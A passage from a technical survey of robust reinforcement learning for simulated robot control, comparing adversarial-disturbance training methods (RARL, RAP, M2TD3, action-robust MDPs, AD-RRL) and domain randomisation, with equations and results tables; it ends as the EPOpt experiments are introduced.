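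For a harder test, the experimenters froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. RARL's policies kept more of their return than TRPO's, though having trained against similar pushes gave them an advantage. The experimenters also varied the torso's mass around its training value (3.53 in Hopper and Walker2d, 6.36 in HalfCheetah), and then the friction. When friction changed, TRPO's return fell sharply, while RARL's fell less. When mass and friction changed together in Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL did better than TRPO in most combinations.

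These mass results are more impressive because RARL never trained with a different mass. A heavier torso acts like an extra force on the torso, which Hopper's adversary can't reproduce exactly because it can push only the foot.

The 2017 results under a trained adversary appear only as curves. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives numbers for a similar test, using TRPO and the same kind of force adversary. On a normalised scale, RARL raised the return under a newly trained adversary from 0.42 to 0.54 in Hopper and from 0.16 to 0.19 in HalfCheetah, but lowered it from 0.36 to 0.34 in Walker2d. Only the Hopper gain is large relative to the spread between runs. These figures may overstate robustness, since a better-trained adversary could push the returns lower.

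### When the adversary overpowers the policy

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out that a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller when the system is hard to stabilise. As in the robust value iteration experiments, the policy then rarely reaches the states it needs to learn from and can even end up less robust.

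In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed that many of the training states under RARL in a walking task had a low torso, poor balance and almost no forward speed. Their method, RACER, penalises the adversary when the robot is already close to falling, so it has less incentive to make the robot fall. On this task, an adversary that eased off in risky states led to higher returns than one that ignored the risk, while one that pushed harder in those states badly destabilised training.

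RACER's base algorithm, SAC, uses the lower of two critics' estimates. The adversary makes the critics disagree more, which makes the lower estimate too pessimistic, so RACER also penalises the disagreement. *UACER* (2025) instead uses an ensemble of varied critics to stabilise training.

The table shows returns against an adversary trained after the policy was frozen. All four methods use SAC, with five random seeds per task. CAT gradually strengthens the adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) presents QARL, which adds entropy regularisation to the game and gradually makes the adversary less random.

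| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| CAT | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301.1 ± 21.5 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER had the highest average on every task, but with five seeds, all its leads over RARL are within two standard errors. CAT did worse than RARL on all four tasks, and QARL did worse on two. Wu and colleagues also report scores for plain SAC, but they tested it without an adversary, so those scores can't show whether entropy alone would have been enough.

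Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, return to the H-infinity ratio. In their method, CoDRA, the adversary maximises

$$\frac{J_1}{J_2}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t\|w_t\|^2\big]},$$

where $c_t$ is the cost that the policy tries to keep low. Suppose a push of size 1 leads to a total cost of 10 and a push of size 2 leads to a cost of 30. RARL's adversary would choose the larger push. The ratios are 10 and 7.5, so CoDRA's adversary would choose the smaller one. In general, a bigger push pays only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the squared force. The policy's own updates keep the same direction as before, and only their size changes.

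An adversary can make the ratio, as written, enormous by pushing with almost no force, because the cost is positive even when there is no push. The algorithm divides each part of the adversary's update by that part's current average value plus 1, which keeps this incentive from growing without limit. But training may still produce an adversary that pushes very gently, and the method does not guarantee a bound on the worst case.

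Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on two pole-balancing tasks, using DDPG and 20 seeds. They then applied a constant sideways force that the policies hadn't trained with. On the double pendulum, where a fall ends the episode, CoDRA's average cost under a force of 4 was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for RARL. CoDRA fell in 8% of episodes, while the other methods in the main comparison each fell in at least 54%. At a force of 6, beyond the training limit of 5, the difference was marginal, with costs of 7.29 for CoDRA and 8.01 for RARL. CoDRA also had the lowest cost in eight of nine mass combinations. The exception was a light lower link with a heavy upper link, where its cost was almost four times that of the best method.

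Some of this advantage may not come from robustness. With no force and nominal masses, CoDRA's cost was already about 30 times lower than DDPG's, which suggests that CoDRA had learned the task better. DDPG also did well when trained with random pushes, beating RARL at forces up to 2, though CoDRA beat both.

CoDRA showed no clear benefit on the single pendulum, where a fall doesn't end the episode. Lower costs are better. The last column gives each method's worst result over 15 mass combinations.

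| Method | No force | Force of 6 | Worst mass combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| DDPG with randomised masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

On a real robot, an overly strong adversary can also break the hardware. *LiRA* (Kobayashi, 2024) limits how much the disturbances may degrade a learned model's predictions and adjusts the adversary's strength to stay within that limit. With less than two hours of real-world data, a four-legged robot learned a gait that responds to pushes. The pushes were virtual forces in the robot's control software.

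### Training that cycles or diverges

Training may never converge, even when the robot and the adversary are well matched. Suppose the robot can brace to the left or right, and the adversary can send wind from either side. If the wind comes from the left, the robot learns to brace left. The adversary then switches to the right, the robot follows, and the adversary switches back. The equilibrium may require both to randomise between strategies, but with alternating updates, each can keep adapting to the other's latest strategy.

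Alternation can also make training diverge. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a system so simple that we can check it by hand:

$$x_{t+1}=2.7x_t-0.45u_t-0.15w_t,\qquad c_t=x_t^2+u_t^2-2.0736\,w_t^2 .$$

The controller sets $u_t=kx_t$ to keep the cost low, while the adversary chooses the force $w_t$ to raise it and incurs a penalty of 2.0736 per unit of squared force. Without control, the state grows 2.7-fold at every step. At the equilibrium, $k$ is about 5.5.

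Starting from $k=4.6$, the adversary's updates increase the force until the system becomes unstable, even though the state initially shrinks to 63% of its size at each step. The worst disturbance causes a cost of about 3.64 per unit of squared force, which exceeds the adversary's penalty for applying it, so the adversary always gains by pushing harder.

Starting from $k=6.6$ solves this problem because the same figure is only 1.88, so the adversary has a best response, $w_t=2.56x_t$. But when the controller trains again with the adversary fixed, it learns to let the state grow. The penalty on the adversary's force is subtracted from the controller's cost, and this penalty grows with the state. Once $k$ falls below about 3.55, the penalty exceeds the controller's own costs, so a growing state lowers the total. Training pushes $k$ down towards 2.92, where the state would grow by 38% per step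 even without an adversary.

Zhang and colleagues fix this with a double loop. After each small update to the controller, the adversary trains until it reaches its best response. They prove that this converges to the equilibrium if the first controller can already withstand its worst disturbance and the updates are small enough. The drawback is that each controller update requires a full round of adversary training.

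The proof covers linear systems with quadratic costs, and neural-network policies have no such guarantee. The two failures don't carry over directly to RARL, which limits the force and gives the policy no credit for it, but they show that alternating updates can fail even with exact gradients and single-parameter policies.

### Overfitting to one opponent

Training can also converge to a fragile policy. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot walking east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north there and may fall when the wind stops or changes direction. Adding random noise to the adversary's wind doesn't help much, because the robot learns to expect wind that cancels out on average rather than a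 strong, steady wind from an unknown side.

They tested for this by swapping adversaries between training runs. Policies trained against one adversary scored well against that adversary but very badly against those from other runs. Policies trained against three adversaries scored much better after the swap.

Their method, RAP (robustness via adversary populations), draws one adversary at random from a population for each episode. The adversaries start with different random weights, and each trains only on its own episodes. They alter the policy's actions, whereas RARL's adversaries apply outside forces. The table gives average returns over ten seeds, with PPO as the base algorithm. The grid varies the whole robot's mass and friction across a range of settings, while the held-out tests give selected body parts extreme friction.

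| Task and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, grid | 1182 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 |
| HalfCheetah, grid | 5659 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 |
| HalfCheetah, held-out | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 |
| Ant, grid | 6336 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 |
| Ant, held-out | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 |

The population made a large difference in Hopper, a moderate one in HalfCheetah and almost none in Ant. A single adversary slightly lowered Hopper's return on the grid but nearly doubled it on the held-out tests. The held-out results are the fairer comparison because the experimenters used the grid to choose each method's settings. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that RARL did better in 2017 because its designers had picked the points of attack carefully.

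Adding more adversaries doesn't always help. On Hopper, held-out return rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then generally declined. Total training data stayed the same, so each extra adversary left less data for the others, and the policy may have learned to exploit poorly trained opponents.

Averaging over a population also gives weak adversaries as much influence as strong ones. Dong and colleagues therefore train a "herd" of ten adversaries and optimise the policy's average return against the three that lower it most, which amounts to CVaR over the worst 30%. Only those three adversaries train in each round. When all ten trained in every round, the normalised return in Hopper under a newly trained adversary fell from 0.84 to 0.63.

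The paper also offers a theorem to show that a modest number of sufficiently different adversaries can approximate the worst one. But the theorem gives only a lower bound on that number, so it doesn't establish that a small number is enough. The experiments are better evidence. The table shows normalised returns under a newly trained adversary that applies forces.

| Task | Base algorithm | RARL | Population | Herd |
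|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | TRPO | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Hopper | PPO | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| HalfCheetah | TRPO | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Walker2d | TRPO | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The herd did best in every row except Hopper with PPO, where RARL, with a single adversary, matched it. In Hopper, switching RARL from TRPO to PPO improved its return more than adding a herd to TRPO did, so the base algorithm can matter as much as the number of opponents. The comparison may be unfair to the population method, which used ten adversaries here even though three had worked best in Hopper in the 2020 experiments.

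## Adversaries that alter actions or physical parameters

An adversary that applies forces needs a simulator that supports external forces and a designer who decides where to apply them. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, avoid both requirements by letting the adversary interfere with the policy's own actions. The designer sets only one number, $\alpha$, which limits the interference. It is unrelated to SAC's entropy coefficient, which is also written $\alpha$.

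### Replacing an action or blending it

Tessler and colleagues define two versions of the problem. In the probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP), the adversary's action $\bar a_t$ replaces the policy's action $a_t$ with probability $\alpha$ at each step. In the noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP), the environment always carries out a weighted mix of the two:

$$\tilde a_t=(1-\alpha)\,a_t+\alpha\,\bar a_t .$$

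Suppose $\alpha=0.1$, the policy commands a torque of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the adversary commands −1. In the NR-MDP, the robot applies a torque of $0.9\times0.5-0.1\times1=0.35$ at every step. In the PR-MDP, it applies 0.5 on about nine steps in ten and −1 on the others, or about 100 full-strength jerks in a 1,000-step episode. The average torque is 0.35 in both cases, but a robot can compensate for a steady loss of torque more easily than for a sudden jerk. Tessler and colleagues compare the PR-MDP to someone pushing the robot and the NR-MDP to a constant force, such as extra weight.

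The two versions also call for different kinds of policy. In the PR-MDP, the robust Bellman update splits into two separate parts:

$$V(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a)+\alpha\min_b Q(s,b),\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

The policy's best action doesn't depend on what the adversary picks at the same step, so a deterministic policy is always good enough. The update resembles the one for a contamination set, except that the adversary can only send the robot to states the robot could reach with its own motors.

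In the NR-MDP, the agent's and adversary's actions combine before they take effect, and a random policy can do better than a deterministic one. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a single-state problem whose reward is $\tilde a^2$, where $\tilde a$ is the combined action. With $\alpha=0.1$, a policy that always plays 1 scores 0.64, because the adversary plays −1 and the combined action is 0.8. A policy that plays 1 or −1 with equal probability scores at least 0.81 on average, because the adversary doesn't know which one it will play.

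### What an altered action can imitate

In the NR-MDP with $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary can imitate any loss of motor strength up to 20%. It reaches 20% by always playing the opposite of the policy's command, which turns $a$ into $0.8a$. It can imitate a 30% loss only while the policy commands no more than half of full torque.

Changes to the body or the surroundings are harder to imitate by altering actions. Extra weight acts like an added force, but joint torques can reproduce only part of it. While a hopper is in the air, for example, no joint torque can change the path of its centre of mass, so altered actions can't imitate stronger gravity or wind. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, note that the NR-MDP can't reproduce RARL's outside forces either.

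In the PR-MDP, the robot executes the policy's action unchanged on 90% of steps and follows the nominal physics exactly on those steps. A permanent change in mass, friction or motor strength doesn't fit this pattern, so the worst-case guarantee doesn't cover it. If a policy trained this way copes with a heavier torso, it does so because it has learned to recover from jerks, and that skill also helps with the extra mass.

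### From a guarantee to a heuristic

For a PR-MDP with a finite number of states, Tessler and colleagues give an algorithm that repeats three steps:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and compute the policy's best reply.
2. In each state, find the adversary's most harmful action.
3. Move the adversary's policy a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards those actions.

Each round multiplies the largest remaining error in the values by at most $1-\eta(1-\gamma)$, so the values converge to those of the Nash equilibrium. With $\eta=1$ the rate is the same as for the robust Bellman update, and with $\eta=0.1$ convergence is about ten times slower. In an NR-MDP, the second step would require solving a small game between randomized policies in every state, so the convergence proof for the simple algorithm doesn't apply.

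For continuous control, Tessler and colleagues add an adversary network to DDPG. Because the game is zero-sum, the policy and the adversary can share one critic. At each step the robot carries out the altered action, plus exploration noise, and stores the result. The critic then trains towards

$$r+\gamma\big[(1-\alpha)\,Q(s',\pi(s'))+\alpha\,Q(s',\nu(s'))\big]$$

for the PR-MDP, where $\nu$ is the adversary's policy. For the NR-MDP, the target is the value of the blended action:

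$$r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\,(1-\alpha)\pi(s')+\alpha\nu(s')\big).$$

The policy moves towards actions with higher values and the adversary towards actions with lower values, with several policy updates for each adversary update. No guarantee applies to these networks. In the NR-MDP, DDPG's deterministic policy is also a problem, because the best policy may have to be random.

### Changed masses and unperturbed gains

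Tessler and colleagues tuned both methods on Hopper. They trained each configuration with five random seeds and ran the final policies for 100 episodes on masses not seen in training, with no adversary present. The PR-MDP worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15, while results for the NR-MDP followed no clear pattern. They then used $\alpha = 0.1$ for both methods on other tasks, including Walker2d, Humanoid and InvertedPendulum. The PR-MDP used ten policy updates for each adversary update, and the NR-MDP used one.

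Both methods beat plain DDPG on most tasks when the mass changed. The PR-MDP did better than the NR-MDP in Hopper, but not on every task. The returns appear only as curves, so the size of the gains is hard to judge. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the PR-MDP lacked robustness in some of its own experiments.

On InvertedPendulum, the PR-MDP did clearly worse than plain DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings chosen for Hopper may not suit other tasks, or that the adversary was strong enough to stop the policy from learning to balance the pole. In a separate test, updating the adversary more often also lowered performance.

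On most tasks, both methods beat DDPG even without any perturbation. Tessler and colleagues suggest that training for altered actions acts as regularisation. Exploration probably also helps the PR-MDP, since the adversary's actions take the robot to states it wouldn't otherwise visit. The PR-MDP outperformed the baseline even without any other exploration noise. When the experimenters collected data without the adversary but kept the robust updates, the PR-MDP lost its advantage, while the NR-MDP kept most of its own.

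### Adding noise to the updates

Kamalaruban and colleagues kept the NR-MDP's adversary and changed how the two players learn. Ordinary gradient training can stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium. In their example, the policy has one parameter $\theta$, the adversary has one parameter $\omega$, and the policy's score is

$$f(\theta,\omega)=\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega .$$

The equilibrium is at $(0,0)$, where the score is 0. At $\theta=1$ and $\omega=0.5$, the score is −0.25 and both gradients are zero, so training stops. But with $\omega$ fixed at 0.5, this $\theta$ gives the policy its lowest score, so moving $\theta$ in either direction would raise it. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that gradient training ends at a point of this kind whenever it starts with $\theta\omega>0.5$.

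Their remedy is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each update:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta J+\sigma\sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The adversary's update uses its own noise and the opposite sign on its gradient. In theory, the method samples from a distribution over policies instead of searching for a single best one. In practice, it averages the parameters from several noisy updates into one policy, and the noise shrinks during training. The proof shows only that, starting from one of the false stopping points, two noisy updates bring the pair slightly closer to the equilibrium on average.

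Kamalaruban and colleagues tested the method with DDPG on eight MuJoCo tasks, using $\alpha=0.1$, five seeds and 500,000 training steps. They then changed the mass and friction, with no adversary present. According to their curves, the noisy updates beat both the original NR-MDP training and another gradient method, Extra-Adam, including on InvertedPendulum. A version built on TD3 also outperformed SAC on every task except Walker.

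The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the experimenters chose the best exploration settings for each task from 24 combinations for their own method but from only 6 for the others. It is also unclear how much the adversary contributed. When they removed it and trained plain DDPG with noisy updates, the policy did as well as or better than policies trained with ordinary gradients against an adversary. Noise in the updates may therefore explain much of the robustness. However, the noise can't enlarge the set of changes that the adversary imitates, which is still the set defined by the NR-MDP.

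### Letting the adversary set the simulator's parameters

If the designer knows which masses or friction coefficients are uncertain, the adversary can set their values directly. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method ...* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) does this with M2TD3 (max-min TD3). The designer gives a range for each uncertain parameter, and the simulator must accept new values at the start of every episode. The policy doesn't take these values as input, so they don't need to be known on a real robot.

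The critic does see them. It estimates $Q(s,a,\omega)$, where $\omega$ now stands for the physical parameters, and trains towards

$$r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s'),\omega\big).$$

The parameters are the same on both sides of the update, so the critic assumes that a heavy torso stays heavy for the rest of the episode. The policy and the adversary then work on the objective

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\omega}\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[Q(s,\pi(s),\omega)\big],$$

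where the average is over stored states. M2TD3 keeps five candidates for the worst parameters and updates them as follows:

1. On a batch of stored states, the critic estimates the policy's average value under each candidate.
2. The policy moves towards higher value under the worst candidate.
3. At the same time, the worst candidate moves towards parameters that lower the value further.
4. The algorithm redraws a candidate at random if it is too close to another one or is rarely the worst.

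New episodes use random parameters at first, and later mostly use values near the worst-case candidates. Keeping several candidates is useful because the worst-case value can change abruptly during training. In HalfCheetah, the worst friction coefficient moved between 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0, and a single candidate could get stuck at one of these values. In InvertedPendulum with an uncertain pole mass, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten.

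Tanabe and colleagues built 19 tests from six MuJoCo environments, with one to three uncertain parameters each. They trained ten policies per method and evaluated each policy on every combination of ten values per parameter. The table shows six of the tests. Plain TD3 trained only in the nominal environment, while domain randomisation trained TD3 on parameters drawn uniformly from the range.

| Task and uncertain parameters | TD3, worst case | Domain randomisation, worst case | M2TD3, worst case | Domain randomisation, average | M2TD3, average |
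|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, torso and leg mass | 1590 | 1640 | 4130 | 6320 | 5440 |
| Walker, friction 0.1 to 4 | 680 | 2190 | 2830 | 3590 | 3700 |
| InvertedPendulum, pole mass 1 to 31 | 24 | 318 | 822 | 932 | 966 |
| HalfCheetah, friction 0.1 to 4 | −340 | 3190 | 3140 | 5930 | 3890 |
| Hopper, friction 0.1 to 3 | 400 | 528 | 621 | 2570 | 2680 |
| Hopper, friction 0.1 to 2 | 2840 | 3420 | 2880 | 3440 | 2960 |

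M2TD3 had the better worst-case return in 13 of the 19 tests, and domain randomisation in the other 6. The counts were reversed for average return, although many of the differences were small compared with the spread between runs.

In the two Hopper rows, worst-case return depended heavily on the friction range. With friction up to 2, even plain TD3 had a worst case close to its nominal return, and M2TD3 brought no clear benefit. Extending the range to 3 cut every method's worst case to a fraction of its former value. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that when returns vary little over the range, a good average implies a good worst case, and the average is easier to optimise. They also tried a softer version of M2TD3 that weights each candidate by how often it is the worst. It had a better worst case than M2TD3 in 9 of the 19 tests.

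A comparison by Tanabe and colleagues suggests that rectangularity can worsen worst-case performance. They adapted M3DDPG from multi-agent learning and compared it with a version of their own method that also uses DDPG. M3DDPG lets the adversary pick new worst-case parameters at every step, while their method keeps the parameters fixed. Their method had a better worst case in 17 of the 19 tests. In the HalfCheetah friction test, its worst-case return was 2,240, compared with −130 for M3DDPG. This supports the concern that an adversary with too much freedom makes the policy too cautious.

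M2TD3's adversary can reproduce a wrong mass or friction coefficient exactly, which altered actions can't do. But it varies only the parameters that the designer lists, within chosen ranges, and holds them constant during each episode. It doesn't cover delays, sudden pushes or faults in the simulator's contact model. All the tests used the same ranges as training, so they don't measure performance outside those ranges. The ranges are also easy to choose badly. In two of the Hopper tests, the torso's mass ranged from 0.1 to 3.0, which excludes the nominal value of 3.53. Tanabe and colleagues also extended the method to an adversary that applies forces, and this version also had better worst-case performance than the alternatives.

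### Generating unfavourable trajectories

Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy on bad trajectories without changing the simulator at all. Their method, AD-RRL, aims to maximise CVaR over the worst fraction $q$ of episodes. CVaR has an equivalent form that involves an adversary:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q=\min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\xi(\tau)\,Z(\tau)\big],\qquad 0\le\xi(\tau)\le\frac1q,\quad \mathbb{E}_\tau[\xi(\tau)]=1 .$$

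Here $Z(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$, and $\xi(\tau)$ is the factor by which the adversary changes its probability. With $q=0.1$, the adversary can make any trajectory up to ten times as likely. If the robot falls in one episode out of ten, the adversary can make it fall every time. The budget applies to the whole trajectory rather than to each step.

Bad trajectories are rare by definition, so AD-RRL generates them with a diffusion model. Such a model learns to remove noise from data in many small steps, and can then turn pure noise into a complete trajectory. Predicting a whole trajectory at once avoids the errors that build up when a model predicts one state at a time from its own output. Training repeats four steps:

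1. The policy runs in the nominal environment and stores its trajectories.
2. The diffusion model learns to generate similar trajectories, and another network learns to predict their returns.
3. The diffusion model generates new trajectories from real starting states. At each step of noise removal, the algorithm shifts the predicted states towards lower return.
4. The policy trains on the generated trajectories with A2C (advantage actor-critic), an ordinary on-policy algorithm.

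If noise removal takes $N$ steps, each shift is $\sqrt{2\ln(1/q)/N}$ standard deviations, or about 0.21 for $q=0.1$ and $N=100$. Foffano and colleagues derive this size from the limit of $1/q$ on how much more likely a trajectory may become. But they verify the limit only at the centre of each shifted distribution, and samples further in the harmful direction can exceed it. A smaller $q$ still produces less favourable trajectories, but they aren't exactly the worst fraction $q$ of all trajectories.

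Foffano and colleagues trained on five MuJoCo tasks for 1.5 million steps and then varied the physics:

- body mass, friction and gravity in Hopper and HalfCheetah
- body mass and friction in Walker
- the strength of the motors in Reacher
- cart mass, pole mass and gravity in InvertedPendulum

The baselines included PPO, TRPO, M2TD3, PPO with domain randomisation, PPO with a CVaR constraint, and PolyGRAD, the diffusion method on which AD-RRL builds. In most of the sweeps, AD-RRL's return was higher than or about equal to that of the best baseline. The differences in Reacher were small. The sweeps appear only as curves, but Foffano and colleagues give numbers for the nominal environment:

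| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-RRL | 3280 ± 14 | 4126 ± 247 | 4358 ± 187 |
| PolyGRAD | 3347 ± 52 | 3879 ± 626 | 3489 ± 457 |
| TRPO | 3270 ± 273 | 2015 ± 540 | 3091 ± 268 |
| PPO with CVaR constraint | 2596 ± 298 | 2173 ± 423 | 2164 ± 511 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 2316 ± 482 | 2429 ± 559 | 2385 ± 589 |
| M2TD3 | 362 ± 14 | 3117 ± 55 | 2948 ± 599 |

AD-RRL already has a large lead in the nominal HalfCheetah and Walker environments, so its higher scores under perturbation may only reflect better ordinary learning. Hopper is a fairer test because PolyGRAD scores slightly higher in the nominal environment. PolyGRAD's score falls more than AD-RRL's when the physics changes, which suggests that AD-RRL's shift towards bad trajectories adds robustness.

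The comparison with M2TD3 is much less informative. The M2TD3 baseline scored 362 in the nominal Hopper, whereas the M2TD3 policies that Tanabe and colleagues trained averaged 2,680 over a wide range of friction values. Those policies had trained for at least two million steps, but the gap is so large that the baseline probably wasn't working properly.

AD-RRL's adversary can produce unlucky trajectories, such as those with an awkward start or a bad series of random actions. In principle, changing the probabilities of nominal trajectories can't produce the motion of a heavier robot, for the same reason that a KL set can't. But the diffusion model is approximate, and its shifted trajectories may depart from the nominal physics in ways that happen to resemble a moderate change in mass or friction. In some sweeps, AD-RRL's return fell under extreme changes, although it stayed above the baselines.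 Foffano and colleagues suspect that the model rarely generates trajectories relevant to such changes because it learns to produce ones that are plausible in the nominal environment.

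## Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains the policy in many environments drawn at random, in the hope that the real one will resemble some of them. Unlike adversarial training, it does not search for harmful environments. It works with any base algorithm and needs no second network. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, call it the most widely adopted technique for moving policies from simulation to real robots.

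### A new simulator for each episode

The procedure has four steps:

1. The designer lists the parameters that might be wrong, such as masses, friction, motor strength and delays.
2. The designer gives each parameter a range and a rule for drawing values from it.
3. At each reset, the simulator draws a new value for every parameter and usually keeps it until the episode ends.
4. The base algorithm trains on all the episodes together, as if they came from one environment.

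The distribution from which a parameter is sampled matters as well as its range. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) varied the damping of a robot's joints from 0.2 to 20 times its default. A uniform draw from that range would exceed the default 96% of the time. They instead drew the logarithm of the damping uniformly, which puts about 35% of the draws below the default.

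Some parameters also constrain each other. Dynamic friction, which slows a sliding object, can't exceed static friction, which keeps a resting object from starting to slide. The standard routine in the Isaac Lab simulator draws the two separately and, if the dynamic value is higher, lowers it to match the static one. If both have the same range, they end up equal in half of all episodes. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) avoids this by drawing dynamic friction first and choosing static friction from the values above it.

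Training maximises the average return over these draws, so a bad environment counts only in proportion to its probability. Suppose a fast gait gets a return of 3,000 on an ordinary floor and 500 on a slippery one, while a cautious shuffle gets 2,000 on both. If 10% of episodes have a slippery floor, the fast gait averages 2,750, so training favours it. The shuffle has the higher average only when more than 40% of episodes have a slippery floor. Under the worst-case objective, the shuffle is better if the set of environments includes a slippery floor, however rare.

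Random sampling may rarely produce the most harmful parameter combinations. If a robot falls only when each of four independent parameters is in the worst tenth of its range, uniform sampling produces a fall once in 10,000 episodes. An adversary that sets the parameters could produce one in every episode. This fits the results of Tanabe and colleagues, in which domain randomisation usually had the better average performance and M2TD3 the better worst-case performance.

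### From random textures to random physics

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) randomised simulated camera images. They used supervised learning to train neural networks to locate simple shapes on a table, varying the lighting, clutter, camera position and textures, which were crude random patterns. On 480 real webcam images, the average error was about 1.5 cm. A robot using two of the networks and ordinary planning software picked up its target in 38 of 40 attempts. When the training images contained no clutter, the error on cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

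Peng and colleagues applied the idea to dynamics. Their task was to push a puck across a table to a target with a robot arm, and the policy trained only in simulation. They did little to calibrate the simulator, and the same commands moved the real and simulated arms quite differently. In total they randomised 95 parameters, including these:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Mass of each part of the arm | 0.25 to 4 times default |
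| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times default |
| Controller gains | 0.5 to 2 times default |
| Puck mass | 0.1 to 0.4 kg |
| Puck friction | 0.1 to 5 |
| Table height | 0.73 to 0.77 m |

The simulator also added sensor noise and varied the time between actions at every step. The main policy was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next. It trained with a recurrent version of DDPG for about 100 million steps. As in M2TD3, the critic received the true physical parameters but the policy did not.

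| Policy | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the real robot | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Not recurrent, but given the last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Memoryless | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Memoryless, trained without randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomisation clearly helped on the real robot, since the policy trained without it failed every time. The evidence that memory helped is weaker, because the recurrent policy's lead over the memoryless one is only about 1.5 standard errors. The recurrent policy also succeeded 91% of the time with a packet of chips stuck to the bottom of the puck, which changed its friction.

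### Why memory can help

A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current state, which doesn't show how heavy the puck is. Suppose a light puck needs a push of 1 and a heavy one a push of 3, both are equally common, and the penalty is the squared error. The best push is then 2, which gives a penalty of 1 every time. A policy with memory can start with the same push, observe how far the puck moves, and use the right force from then on.

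The hidden parameters make the problem partially observable, because the state no longer contains everything that determines what happens next. But most of them stay the same for the whole episode, so earlier states and actions reveal something about them. A recurrent network can learn to summarise this history, so the designer doesn't have to decide which parameters it should estimate. In the floor example, a policy with memory could take a few careful steps and then switch to the fast gait if the floor isn't slippery.

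OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) tested whether a recurrent policy uses its memory this way. In 10,000 simulated trials, a robot hand flipped a cube repeatedly. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the network's memory partway through, the next flip was slower, then the times improved again. Redrawing the physical parameters had a similar effect and also made failures more likely. The slowdown after erasing the memory was smaller than the one at the start, so the slow first flip was partly due to awkward starting positions.

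### Training on the worst episodes

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, kept the random sampling but replaced the average with CVaR over the worst fraction $q$ of environments. Their method, EPOpt (ensemble policy optimisation), repeats three steps:

1. It draws 240 sets of physical parameters and runs one episode with each.
2. It keeps the fraction $q$ of episodes with the lowest returns, which is 24 episodes when $q=0.1$.
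3. It updates the policy with TRPO, using only those episodes.

The selection is approximate, since an unlucky episode in an easy environment can also be among the worst. A small $q$ made training unstable at the start, when the policy still needed good episodes to learn from. The experiments below therefore used every episode for the first 100 rounds and the chosen fraction for the last 100.

Rajeswaran and colleagues varied Hopper's torso mass from 3 to 9 and its floor friction from 1.5 to 2.5, along with its joint damping and inertia. The table shows returns over a grid of test environments.

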